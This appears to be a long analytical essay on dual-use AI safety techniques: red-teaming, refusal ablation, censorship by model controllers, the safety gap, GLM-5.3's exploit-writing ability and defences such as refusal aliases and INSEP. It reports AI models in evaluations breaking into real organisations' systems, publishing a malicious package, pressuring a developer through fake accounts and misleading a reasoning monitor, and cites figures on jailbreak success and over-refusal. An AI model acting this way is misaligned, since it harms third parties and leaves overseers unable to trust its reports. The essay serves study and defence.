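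A list of failures, such as the 38,961 recorded attacks released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), becomes mostly a historical record once a developer has fixed the faults behind it. It may still help attackers, because inputs that work on one model often work on others, and Perez and colleagues point out that even those that don't can serve as training data for a new attacker. Publishing a list can also make it less useful to defenders. Anthropic warns that published tests can end up in the training data of new models, which may then pass without being any safer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a 2026 paper on repairing known faults, avoids this problem by having Petri's auditor invent a new scenario for each fault.

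The attacking model is probably the most sensitive of the four. Anyone who obtained its weights could use it to find attacks without having to train such a model. Fixing the target model stops the attacks already found, but the attacking model can search the fixed version for new ones. gmagazine reports that OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that attackers cannot use GPT-Red's abilities.

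How long a list of failures stays useful depends on who runs the target model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using an automated attacker to find and patch faults in a browser agent before criminals exploit them. When the automated attacker discovered a new class of prompt injection, the company shipped a retrained model and tighter safeguards, according to TechInformed. A host can fix a model for all its users at once, but anyone who wanted to preserve a fault in an open-weight model could keep an unpatched copy, and the list of failures would work on that copy indefinitely.

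Hosted models also need continual repair. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025) and relies on finding and fixing attacks quickly.

### Tests that reached real systems

Attack tests can also cause harm by accident, the kind of accident that worried Sagan and Ostro. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 30 July its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems.

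The models were doing *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. These exercises measure how well a model can attack computers. They are not red teaming in the sense of Petri or GPT-Red, but they also involve a capable attacker in surroundings that are supposed to be harmless. The models ran without their usual external safeguards so that the exercises could measure what they could do. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

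In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. The model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

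Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. It now concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

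The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed the model outputs from the incident one at a time, without the history of the attack, it classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the attack, its reasoning clearly treated them as real in only about 1% of cases. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility but did not significantly change its actions. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Judges in a red-teaming loop may be misled in the same way.

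The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to the supply chain, since one outside company had built all four tests. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but the supply chain explains only the open connection, not the differences between models. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time.

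In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that these included using fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise the test.

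### The five questions applied to red teaming

Attackers and defenders run the same search, but an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to deal with every failure. Perez and colleagues list some advantages on the defender's side. Developers can search first, inspect the training data and the model's internals, and limit how many requests outsiders send. The value of that limit is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

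1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the 2022 success rate of 3.7%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. If repairs made the success rate a hundred times smaller, that chance would fall to about 4%, but an attacker who could make 10,000 attempts would again have a 98% chance. A host can prevent that many attempts, or at least make them slow and conspicuous, but nobody can limit attempts against a model on a private machine.

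To automate red teaming, a user needs access to the target's replies, a model that will generate attacks, a judge, and enough computing power to run them. The attacking model's refusals are a weak barrier now that people can remove them from open-weight models.

A host can notice a flood of suspicious requests, but an attacker who runs the search against a downloaded model leaves no trace outside their own machine. Some of the inputs the search finds may also work on hosted models. Accidents can go unnoticed too. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions.

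Delaying all automated red teaming would leave faults for others to find, and the method is already public. But an individual test can wait until someone has confirmed that its environment is isolated. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it began its review. Developers of hosted models can also fix a fault before they publish the input that revealed it.

Attackers without an automated tool can write attacks by hand or copy those already in circulation, so another public auditing program mainly makes their work faster and more convenient. A strong attacking model such as GPT-Red could help them more, since the public alternatives may be much weaker. A new list of failures in a widely used model lets attackers skip the search. The list stays useful until the developer repairs the model or, if the model's weights are public, for as long as people keep using the old copies.

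## Misuse by those who control the model

The attacker in the last four sections was usually an outsider who had to download a model's weights or find a way past its safeguards. A developer already has the weights, chooses the training data and can rewrite the model's instructions at any time. A government may be able to order the developer to make such changes. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model affects only the people who use that copy, but a change to a popular chatbot affects all its users at once, and they may never find out.

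Censorship and manipulation are probably most likely to come from whoever controls the model. This is not true of every kind of misuse. For example, a developer has little to gain from helping strangers commit fraud.

### The censor's toolkit

Ball and Hackemann (2026) make this case most fully in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. Every safeguard withholds something, so they first define misuse. Their definition covers any use that violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, and any use that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decisions behind it. They then go through the stages at which a developer shapes a model.

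Developers filter text before training a model on it, usually to remove private or unsafe material. A censor can use the same filtering to remove a historical event. Keyword lists are enough to remove particular facts, and trained classifiers can remove a whole viewpoint. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that Chinese companies filter out text containing politically forbidden keywords, and that the Communist Party's newspaper has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training. Censorship can also affect other developers' models. Western models give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese because censorship has already shaped much of the text available in it.

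Whoever selects the labellers or writes the principles for post-training decides what the model will refuse. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must decline. About half of the questions it must decline concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

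A developer can control what a running model tells users by changing its *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that come before each conversation, or by filtering its output. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model. Its tone soon changed, apparently because of new system prompts, and it promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa. Some of the changes also led it to praise Hitler. Journalists testing the Chinese model Yi-large saw it write an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then saw the answer replaced by a refusal.

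Ball and Hackemann compare the three stages as follows:

| | Filtering before training | Post-training | Controls at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Training pipeline | Model weights | Running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
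| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

None of these cases involved steering, ablation, model editing or automated red teaming. A censor could use some of them, for instance model editing to insert a falsehood about a politician, or automated red teaming to find questions that get past a political filter. But ablation mostly works against censors, because it removes refusals. Ball and Hackemann discuss the argument that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the private networks people use to get around internet censorship. Ablating an open-weight model might serve the same purpose, although it could not restore facts the developer kept out of training.

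### What tests of models show

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how common political suppression is, which individual cases cannot show. They made the same lawful, non-violent political requests about China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the place names and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese-developed models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about the foreign democracy and 29% of those about the invented place. One of the four, Kimi, helped to organise a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for Chinese cities.

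The models also refused requests that involved mobilising people more often than requests that only expressed a view. Among requests that supported the government, they refused 54% of the first kind and 24% of the second. Earlier research found that Chinese censors similarly suppress collective action more than criticism. The models also refused many requests that only criticised the government, but apparently not because they mistook criticism for mobilisation. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four recognised 95% of such criticism as involving no mobilisation.

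The experiment shows that these models treat China differently, but it doesn't show why. The cause could be regulation, training data or the developer's own caution. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) found more refusals and more inaccurate answers on 145 political questions in models from China than in models from elsewhere. They also warn that their results don't show the cause.

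American models show a weaker version of the pattern. The four that Liu and colleagues tested refused 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, asked ten commercial models for material criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but not against the king of Thailand or China's leader.

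A gap like this can arise without a censor, for instance from general caution about legal trouble. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority. Safety training can therefore benefit an authoritarian government even if nobody designed it to do so.

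### The bad principal problem

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call the general problem the *bad principal problem*. The *principal* is the person or organisation an AI system is aligned with, usually its developer. Better alignment reduces misuse when, for example, a user wants help with a biological weapon and the developer does not want the system to give it, but it makes harm easier when the principal is the one who intends it.

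Alignment makes a system both more useful to a bad principal and safer for that principal to use. A dictator might hesitate to rely on a surveillance system that could fail catastrophically, and making the system more reliable would remove that reason for restraint.

Guest and colleagues propose to keep powerful systems away from malicious principals through licences, control over large computing clusters, better security and limits on releasing the weights of the most powerful models. These measures rely on the licensing authority being more trustworthy than the applicants. They offer little protection against a government that is itself the malicious principal, except where other countries can restrict its access to chips or models.

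Developers could also train a model to refuse its own principal. GPT-4, for example, resisted giving harmful answers even when its designers asked for them. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this safeguard unstable, because designers can train the resistance away. It may also be easy to get around. *The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, 2026) found that some leading models refused open authoritarian requests, but that every model complied with disguised ones.

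### Does better alignment mean more misuse?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply the problem to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems that outperform people at almost every intellectual task. A misaligned AGI might seek power for its own ends and take control from humanity, while an aligned one might give the same power to the people who control it. Because of the second danger, Friederich (2023) suggests in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* that democracies might aim for an unaligned "symbiotic" AGI instead.

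Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that alignment does not by definition increase misuse. Whether it does depends partly on whose goals the system follows. If a system is aligned with one group, its members can use it against everyone else, unless the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally. Alignment can also be partial, enough to prevent a takeover but too little for a would-be dictator to rely on. Or it can be static, meaning the system keeps its original goals even when its controllers' goals change. That would make a long, changing plan harder to carry out, though static alignment can become misalignment as people's goals change.

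They are less optimistic about existing techniques. Human feedback and direct changes to a model's activations give anyone with enough access fine-grained control, including the ability to replace the model's original goals with their own. A system aligned with everyone at release may not stay that way. Training a model to be helpful can also increase misuse by users. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them.

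Some approaches may avoid most of the trade-off. Besides robustness research, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest giving systems limited goals, and *AI control*, which monitors a possibly untrustworthy system and blocks harmful actions whether or not the system's goals are good. They admit that all this is speculative. AI control could also be used for censorship, since a monitor that can block dangerous output can also block criticism, as the filter on Yi-large seems to have done.

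### Techniques or concentrated control?

All of this evidence is consistent with the view that the fault lies with concentrated power. Governments censored newspapers and search engines long before language models existed, and they can ban a model they dislike, as China does with Western ones. A biased chatbot does much less damage if its users know about the bias and can easily switch to another.

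That is mostly right, but the techniques affect how much a controller can do without being caught. The changes to Grok were crude enough to go wrong in public. A more precise method might have produced the intended bias without the praise of Hitler, and fewer people would have noticed. Better control over a model therefore adds a risk when the controller means harm, even if the same improvement would be welcome in other cases.

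Abandoning alignment would not solve the problem, because models without it are dangerous too. Ball and Hackemann point to reported suicides after conversations with poorly aligned chatbots, and to the help that unprotected models could give criminals and terrorists. The danger would grow as systems acted more independently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that even if alignment inevitably increased misuse, it could still be worthwhile, depending on how much it reduced the risk of an AI takeover. Stopping the research now would also leave censors with the methods they already use.

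### Oversight, tests and competition

Ball and Hackemann's remedies therefore address who controls a model more than the technique used to align it. They want public oversight, with independent auditors who can see the policies and data behind a model's alignment. This depends on courts and regulators willing to act. They note that the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship but might protect a company that manipulates its own model. Oversight also fails if courts and regulators cannot reach the developer or if the state is the censor.

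For those cases they want standard tests for suppression and political bias that work without the developer's cooperation. Such tests are harder to design than they look, because counting only refusals would miss evasive answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated their requests in Chinese, 23% of the answers evaded the request without refusing it, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) think evaluators can detect general political bias fairly easily, but they worry about future models with *secret loyalties*, which would work for a hidden master and might behave well when tested.

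The third remedy is competition, since exposing a biased model helps little if users have no alternative. Ball and Hackemann count fewer than ten providers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products depend. Still, in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found ideological differences between models from different regions, and even among American models. Models would differ less if developers applied the rules of the strictest large market to all their users to avoid the expense of separate versions.

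### The cost of a few trusted holders

Guest and colleagues want fewer people to hold the most powerful models, while Ball and Hackemann want more independent providers. Both groups can be right because they worry about different harms.

If each organisation that holds a tool has the same independent chance of misusing it, the chance of at least one misuse grows with the number of holders. For example, if each holder's chance is 1%, an invented figure, the chance of at least one misuse is 1% with one holder and almost 10% with ten. Fewer holders are therefore safer when a single misuse could be catastrophic, as with a biological weapon.

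With censorship, by contrast, the expected share of people affected doesn't depend on the number of holders. If n holders serve equal shares of the public and each has a probability q of misusing the tool, that share is n × q × 1/n = q, or 1%. But with one holder, there is a 1% chance that everyone is censored at once, with no other model to compare theirs with. With ten holders acting independently, the chance is q¹⁰, or practically zero. The real figure would be much higher, since one government can put pressure on every company in its territory. Even so, reducing ten holders to one lowers the risk of a single catastrophic misuse but raises the risk that everyone is censored at once.

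Restricting these tools can also take them away from the people best placed to expose misuse by whoever controls the model, such as outside researchers looking for planted falsehoods or hidden loyalties. If the developer or the government runs a vetted access scheme, a possible culprit can choose who investigates it.

A trusted holder of a powerful model may also come under pressure, even from its own government, to change what it allows. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for every lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or killing without human involvement. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and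 baseless’*). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). People will disagree about whether the company or the government should have had the final say.

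## Measuring what a safety tool adds to an attacker

Restricting a tool keeps it from outside researchers as well as attackers, so a restriction makes sense only if the tool would have helped attackers a lot. Estimating this added help, called the marginal risk, requires knowing how often the model agrees to harmful requests, how often it succeeds when it agrees, and what the attacker could have done without the tool. Researchers have measured the first two for many models but have paid less attention to the third, even though the marginal risk is close to zero when attackers could do almost as much without the tool.

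### The safety gap

The *safety gap* is the difference between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them. In July 2025, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, released software to measure it. The software, described in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), tests an open-weight model, removes its safeguards by fine-tuning or refusal ablation, then repeats the tests.

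Ideally the tests would use realistic dangerous questions, with experts' answers to compare against. The researchers knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a security risk. Instead they measured two things separately. *Compliance* is the share of openly harmful questions that a model answers instead of refusing, according to a judge model. *Accuracy* is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 harmless questions, which stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. The software takes whichever option the model considers most probable, so a refusal doesn't count as ignorance. The score is the product of the two:

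effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Dombrowski and colleagues tried this on five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights. On the biology questions, accuracy rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. However, most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. For a model with 85% accuracy, going from 5% to 95% compliance would raise the score from 0.04 to 0.81.

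The gap grew with model size. Larger models contained more knowledge but also refused more reliably, so the original models' scores stayed roughly level, mostly below 0.05. Without safeguards, the scores rose with size. A developer who tested only the released versions would have missed this. In 2025 the researchers found no public sign that the leading developers of open-weight models were testing them with the safeguards removed.

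Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score about 25% by guessing at random. The usual correction for guessing subtracts this 25% and rescales the rest. It lowers the smallest model's score from 55% to 40% and the largest's from 85% to 80%, so the largest knows about twice as much as the smallest, rather than about one and a half times as much. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes, which would make their score too high. They tested only two families of models, neither with safeguards designed to resist tampering.

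Ablation can carry a small marginal risk even when the safety gap is large. The gap is the difference between a stripped model and an intact one, but an attacker without ablation could have fine-tuned the model instead. In these tests, fine-tuning typically made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, while ablation barely affected them. For someone able to do either, the main benefits of ablation are this smaller loss of quality and the savings in money and effort. The comparison excludes the largest model, which the researchers fine-tuned but could not ablate on their hardware.

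The software removes safeguards to measure what they were holding back, so releasing it was itself a dual-use decision. A shorter account, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), explains that standard attacks had led to sturdier image-recognition systems and that the team hoped for the same effect on open-weight models. The team withheld the answers to its harmful test questions, although the fine-tuning data pairs a few dozen harmful requests with compliant answers. Both removal methods were already public, so the release gave a capable attacker little that was new. But it made the methods more convenient, and Nanda said he had underestimated convenience when his group published refusal ablation.

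### GLM-5.3

Llama 3 could answer questions about computer security, but newer models can carry out attacks. An *exploit* is a program that uses a flaw in other software to do something the software's owner did not allow. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. By September GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), was nearly as capable. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety tests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

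In its own tests, published on 29 September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 56. Blanco (2026) repeats these figures in *GLM-5.3*. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. The difference of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2.3 points even if every attempt was independent. The test therefore does not show either that Mythos Preview is better at this task or that the two models are equal.

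Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also tested the model's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but noted that defenders can use it too.

Anthropic sells models that compete with Z.ai's, so independent results are useful here. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards body NIST, published an assessment on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues quote its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October the security firm Irregular reported on 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*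 (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular used the version that Z.ai officially released, so nobody had to remove any safeguards first.

### A worked example

Let s be the share of harmful tasks that a model completes when it tries, and c the share of requests it agrees to try. Then

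successes per 100 requests = 100 × c × s

A model with s = 12%, roughly GLM-5.3's rate on the exploit test, would succeed 0.6 times per 100 plainly worded requests if it agreed to only 5% of them, like most of the original Llama 3 models. Ablation that raised compliance to 100% would raise the number of successes to 12, twenty times as many.

That is the safety gap. To find the marginal risk, replace the 5% with the compliance an attacker could get by simpler means. If c₀ is that figure and ablation brings compliance to 100% without making the model less able, ablation adds

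100 × s × (1 − c₀)

The low and high ends of Anthropic's range for simple techniques give very different results:

| What the attacker would do without ablation | Compliance | Successes per 100 requests | Added by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask plainly | 5% (assumed) | 0.6 | 11.4 |
| Use simple techniques, at their least effective | 64% | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Use simple techniques, at their most effective | 100% | 12 | 0 |

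Even the 4.3 is probably too high. If exploit-writing performance fell by the 5% to 30% that Yamaguchi and colleagues typically found on reasoning tests, s would drop to between 11.4% and 8.4%, and ablation would add only 3.7 to 0.7 successes. At a loss of 36%, it would add none. Simple techniques may also make a model's answers worse, which would raise the number of successes ablation adds, so a proper comparison has to measure s separately for each method.

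An attacker can also try again. If each attempt to get past the safeguards worked 64% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of three attempts would work 95% of the time, and ablation would add about 0.6 successes per 100 tasks. But a model that has refused a request once is more likely to refuse it again, so for determined attackers the figure is probably between 0.6 and 4.3.

All this assumes that a model is equally good at the tasks it accepts and the tasks it refuses. If developers have trained it to refuse mostly the hardest and most dangerous tasks, s will be lower for those, and multiplying the averages will exaggerate what ablation adds.

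### Whose baseline?

The rows of the table describe different people. Someone who would ask plainly and give up if refused gains a great deal from an ablated model, while someone who already knows how to get past the safeguards gains much less. Ablation would add an average of 10.7 successes per 100 requests if 90 of every 100 would-be attackers were of the first kind, and 5.0 if only 10 were. But a working exploit is only part of an attack, and people who give up at the first refusal are unlikely to do the rest well, so an average that counts everyone equally will tend to overstate the harm.

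The first row may hardly apply to GLM-5.3. A model that refuses none of Irregular's tasks has c₀ = 100% for those tasks, so ablation adds nothing, even for an inexperienced attacker. The danger comes from the model's ability and the release of its weights.

The release needs its own baseline, which is the models and methods attackers already had. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing exploits as the model before it. If that held for the 12% in the example, the earlier model would have succeeded less than 6% of the time, and the new release would add more than 6 successes per 100 attempts, which is more than ablation adds in the second row. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that the earlier model, GLM-5.2, already had cyber capabilities similar to those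 of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the bugs that advanced models find, often at lower cost. A model therefore adds less risk when attackers are already skilled. But skilled attackers have limited time, and a model that works unattended lets them attack more targets.

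Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that most attackers aren't held up by any one task but could benefit greatly from a private model that helps with many. For example, if an attack has five stages and an unaided attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A tool that raised the chance at one stage to 70% would bring the total to 4.4%, while a tool that did so at all five would bring it to nearly 17%. Testing stages one at a time can therefore make a general-purpose model look much less useful to an attacker than it is. This matters less for ablation, because an attacker with an open-weight model can usually remove refusals at every stage by fine-tuning instead.

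### The missing attacks

On 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher and writer Nathan Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. This is a reasonable objection to estimates that come entirely from simulated tests, because a high success rate in a laboratory does not show that criminals want the model, can run it, or will prefer it to the tools they have.

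How much we can infer from the silence depends on how likely a public attribution would have been. Attackers have no reason to name the model they used, and a model run on a private machine leaves no record with its developer. Suppose a dangerous model had a 20% chance of leading to a publicly attributed attack within five weeks, and a harmless one had no chance. Someone who was 50% sure that GLM-5.3 was dangerous should then be 44% sure after five weeks without such an attack. The 20% is invented, but a much higher figure would be hard to defend for so short a period, though a year without an attributed attack would be stronger evidence.

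Lambert soon returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), which discusses a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that some were calling "Black October". He describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models seemed to start materialising. He also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the exchange Binance, but considers the cryptocurrency industry a poor indicator because thieves have robbed it for years.

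These disclosures do not refute his earlier point, because disclosing a flaw is different from using it in an attack. Nobody appears to have publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by early December either. But if AI models are causing the surge in disclosures, the laboratory results are harder to dismiss as artificial.

### Common errors

Several mistakes recur in estimates of what a tool adds:

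- Counting compliance as capability. A small model with its refusals removed may answer every question and get many of the answers wrong. HarmBench's success rates include botched attempts at a harmful task, so they belong in the place of c in the formula, not s.
- Crediting the tool with everything the model can do. In the example the stripped model succeeds 12 times per 100 requests, but ablation is responsible for at most 4.3 of those if the attacker knows the simpler techniques.
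- Mistaking memory for skill. In a separate test, Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, although in some it only supported a finding the model had already made. Such a score may overstate how well the model would do on unfamiliar software.
- Treating one stage as the whole attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another open-weight model, uses a test called ExploitBench that supplies the vulnerability and asks the model to build the exploit. A real attacker must also find a vulnerability, reach a system that has it, and avoid detection.
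- Reading "at least once" as "reliably". A model that completes a scenario in one run out of many gets the same credit as one that completes it every time. This matters little to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and a great deal to one who will be locked out after the first failure.
- Ignoring what defenders gain.

The last of these is the hardest to correct because the gains to defenders, which can be large, are difficult to express in the same units. Anthropic reports that the defenders who received Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 across 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). When defenders fix a flaw first, attackers can no longer use it against updated systems. If defenders had already fixed half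 the flaws in the worked example, ablation would add about 2.2 successes instead of 4.3.

These gains come from the models, though, so an estimate for ablation should count only what ablation itself adds for defenders. If a model refuses to help a legitimate security team, removing its refusals helps that team, and the gain can be calculated with the same formula. If the model already cooperates, or the team has vetted access to a better one, ablation adds little. Finding a flaw protects users only once someone writes a fix and they install it. Lambert expects the surge in newly reported vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to attacks are already strained.

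## Building models that resist being turned

Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can stop the people who download them from using steering, ablation or editing. But the developer can change the model before release to make these tools less effective. In the last section's formula, an attacker's successes depend on c, the share of harmful requests the model attempts, and s, the share of those attempts it completes. Some defences keep c low by making refusal harder to remove. Others lower s by keeping a dangerous ability out of the model or deleting it before release.

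### Hiding the refusal signal

To ablate a model, an attacker first has to find the refusal direction by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests. A method from Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, aims to spoil that comparison. It rewrites the weights that produce the refusal signal so that they produce a small random pattern, or *alias*, instead. If r is the refusal direction and a is the alias, an output h becomes

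h' = h − (r · h)r + (r · h)a

The first two terms are the projection that ablation uses. The last term preserves the strength of the signal along the alias direction a, where the attacker has no reason to look. In the earlier example, r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), so r · h was 2.6 and projection gave (1.44, −1.08). With the alias a = (0.08, −0.06), the new output is about (1.65, −1.24), and its component along r is still 0. Truong then adjusts the later layers to respond to the altered activations as they would have to the originals, so the model keeps refusing.

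Truong tested this on two models, using a score that is higher when a model is more inclined to refuse. Ablation lowered the score of an ordinary Llama 3 8B from 10.0 to 5.7, and that of a protected copy from 10.2 to 7.8, so the aliases prevented a little under half of the loss. The score of an ordinary Gemma 2 9B fell from 7.1 to −16.0, and that of a protected one from 7.2 to −1.3. The aliases greatly reduced the loss in Gemma, but ablation still lowered its score considerably.

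The protection lowered Llama's scores only slightly, by 0.35 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and 1.4 on school mathematics. Gemma's scores fell by 4.9 and 22.6 points. Truong attributes Gemma's larger losses to the bigger changes it needed, since aliases also add noise to activations that only partly resemble the refusal signal.

The attacker in these tests recalculated the refusal direction on the protected model, as a real attacker would, but used only the standard method. The aliases also have to be in place before the first release, because if the original weights are already public, an attacker can ablate them instead.

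### Making harmful and harmless requests look alike

An alias moves the difference between harmful and harmless requests, which a more thorough attacker might still find. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to shrink the difference itself. They fine-tune the model so that its activations on the two kinds of request overlap along the direction an attacker would calculate. Their measure of how far apart the two groups lie is

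d = (harmful average − harmless average)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

Suppose the averages along the direction are 5 and 1 and each group has a variance of 1. Then d = 16/2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 3.2 and 2.8, d falls to 0.16/2 = 0.08. Making all the activations ten times smaller would leave d at 8, because the squared gap and the variances would both shrink a hundredfold.

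At each training step, a program picks the requests that are still easiest to tell apart, and the model learns to bring them closer together. Because removing the difference carelessly could also remove refusal, the training rewards the model for continuing to refuse and answer the same requests as before. Refusal has to survive in a form that an attacker can't remove by deleting the direction they target.

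Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six earlier defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Four of their five attacks edited the weights to remove refusal. The other started the model's answer with agreeable words and made the model continue. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, and the team checked separately whether the models still worked. Their results for Qwen2.5 7B show why the second check matters:

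| | No defence | Refusal aliases | INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm under the five attacks | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Well-formed answers | 99.0% | 53.8% | 100% |
| Answers that address the question | 98.7% | 52.7% | 99.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5.1% | 33.0% | 6.4% |
| General knowledge test | 78.2% | 66.3% | 78.3% |

The aliases look slightly better than INSEP on harm alone, partly because they broke the model so that it produced gibberish, which a classifier counts as harmless.

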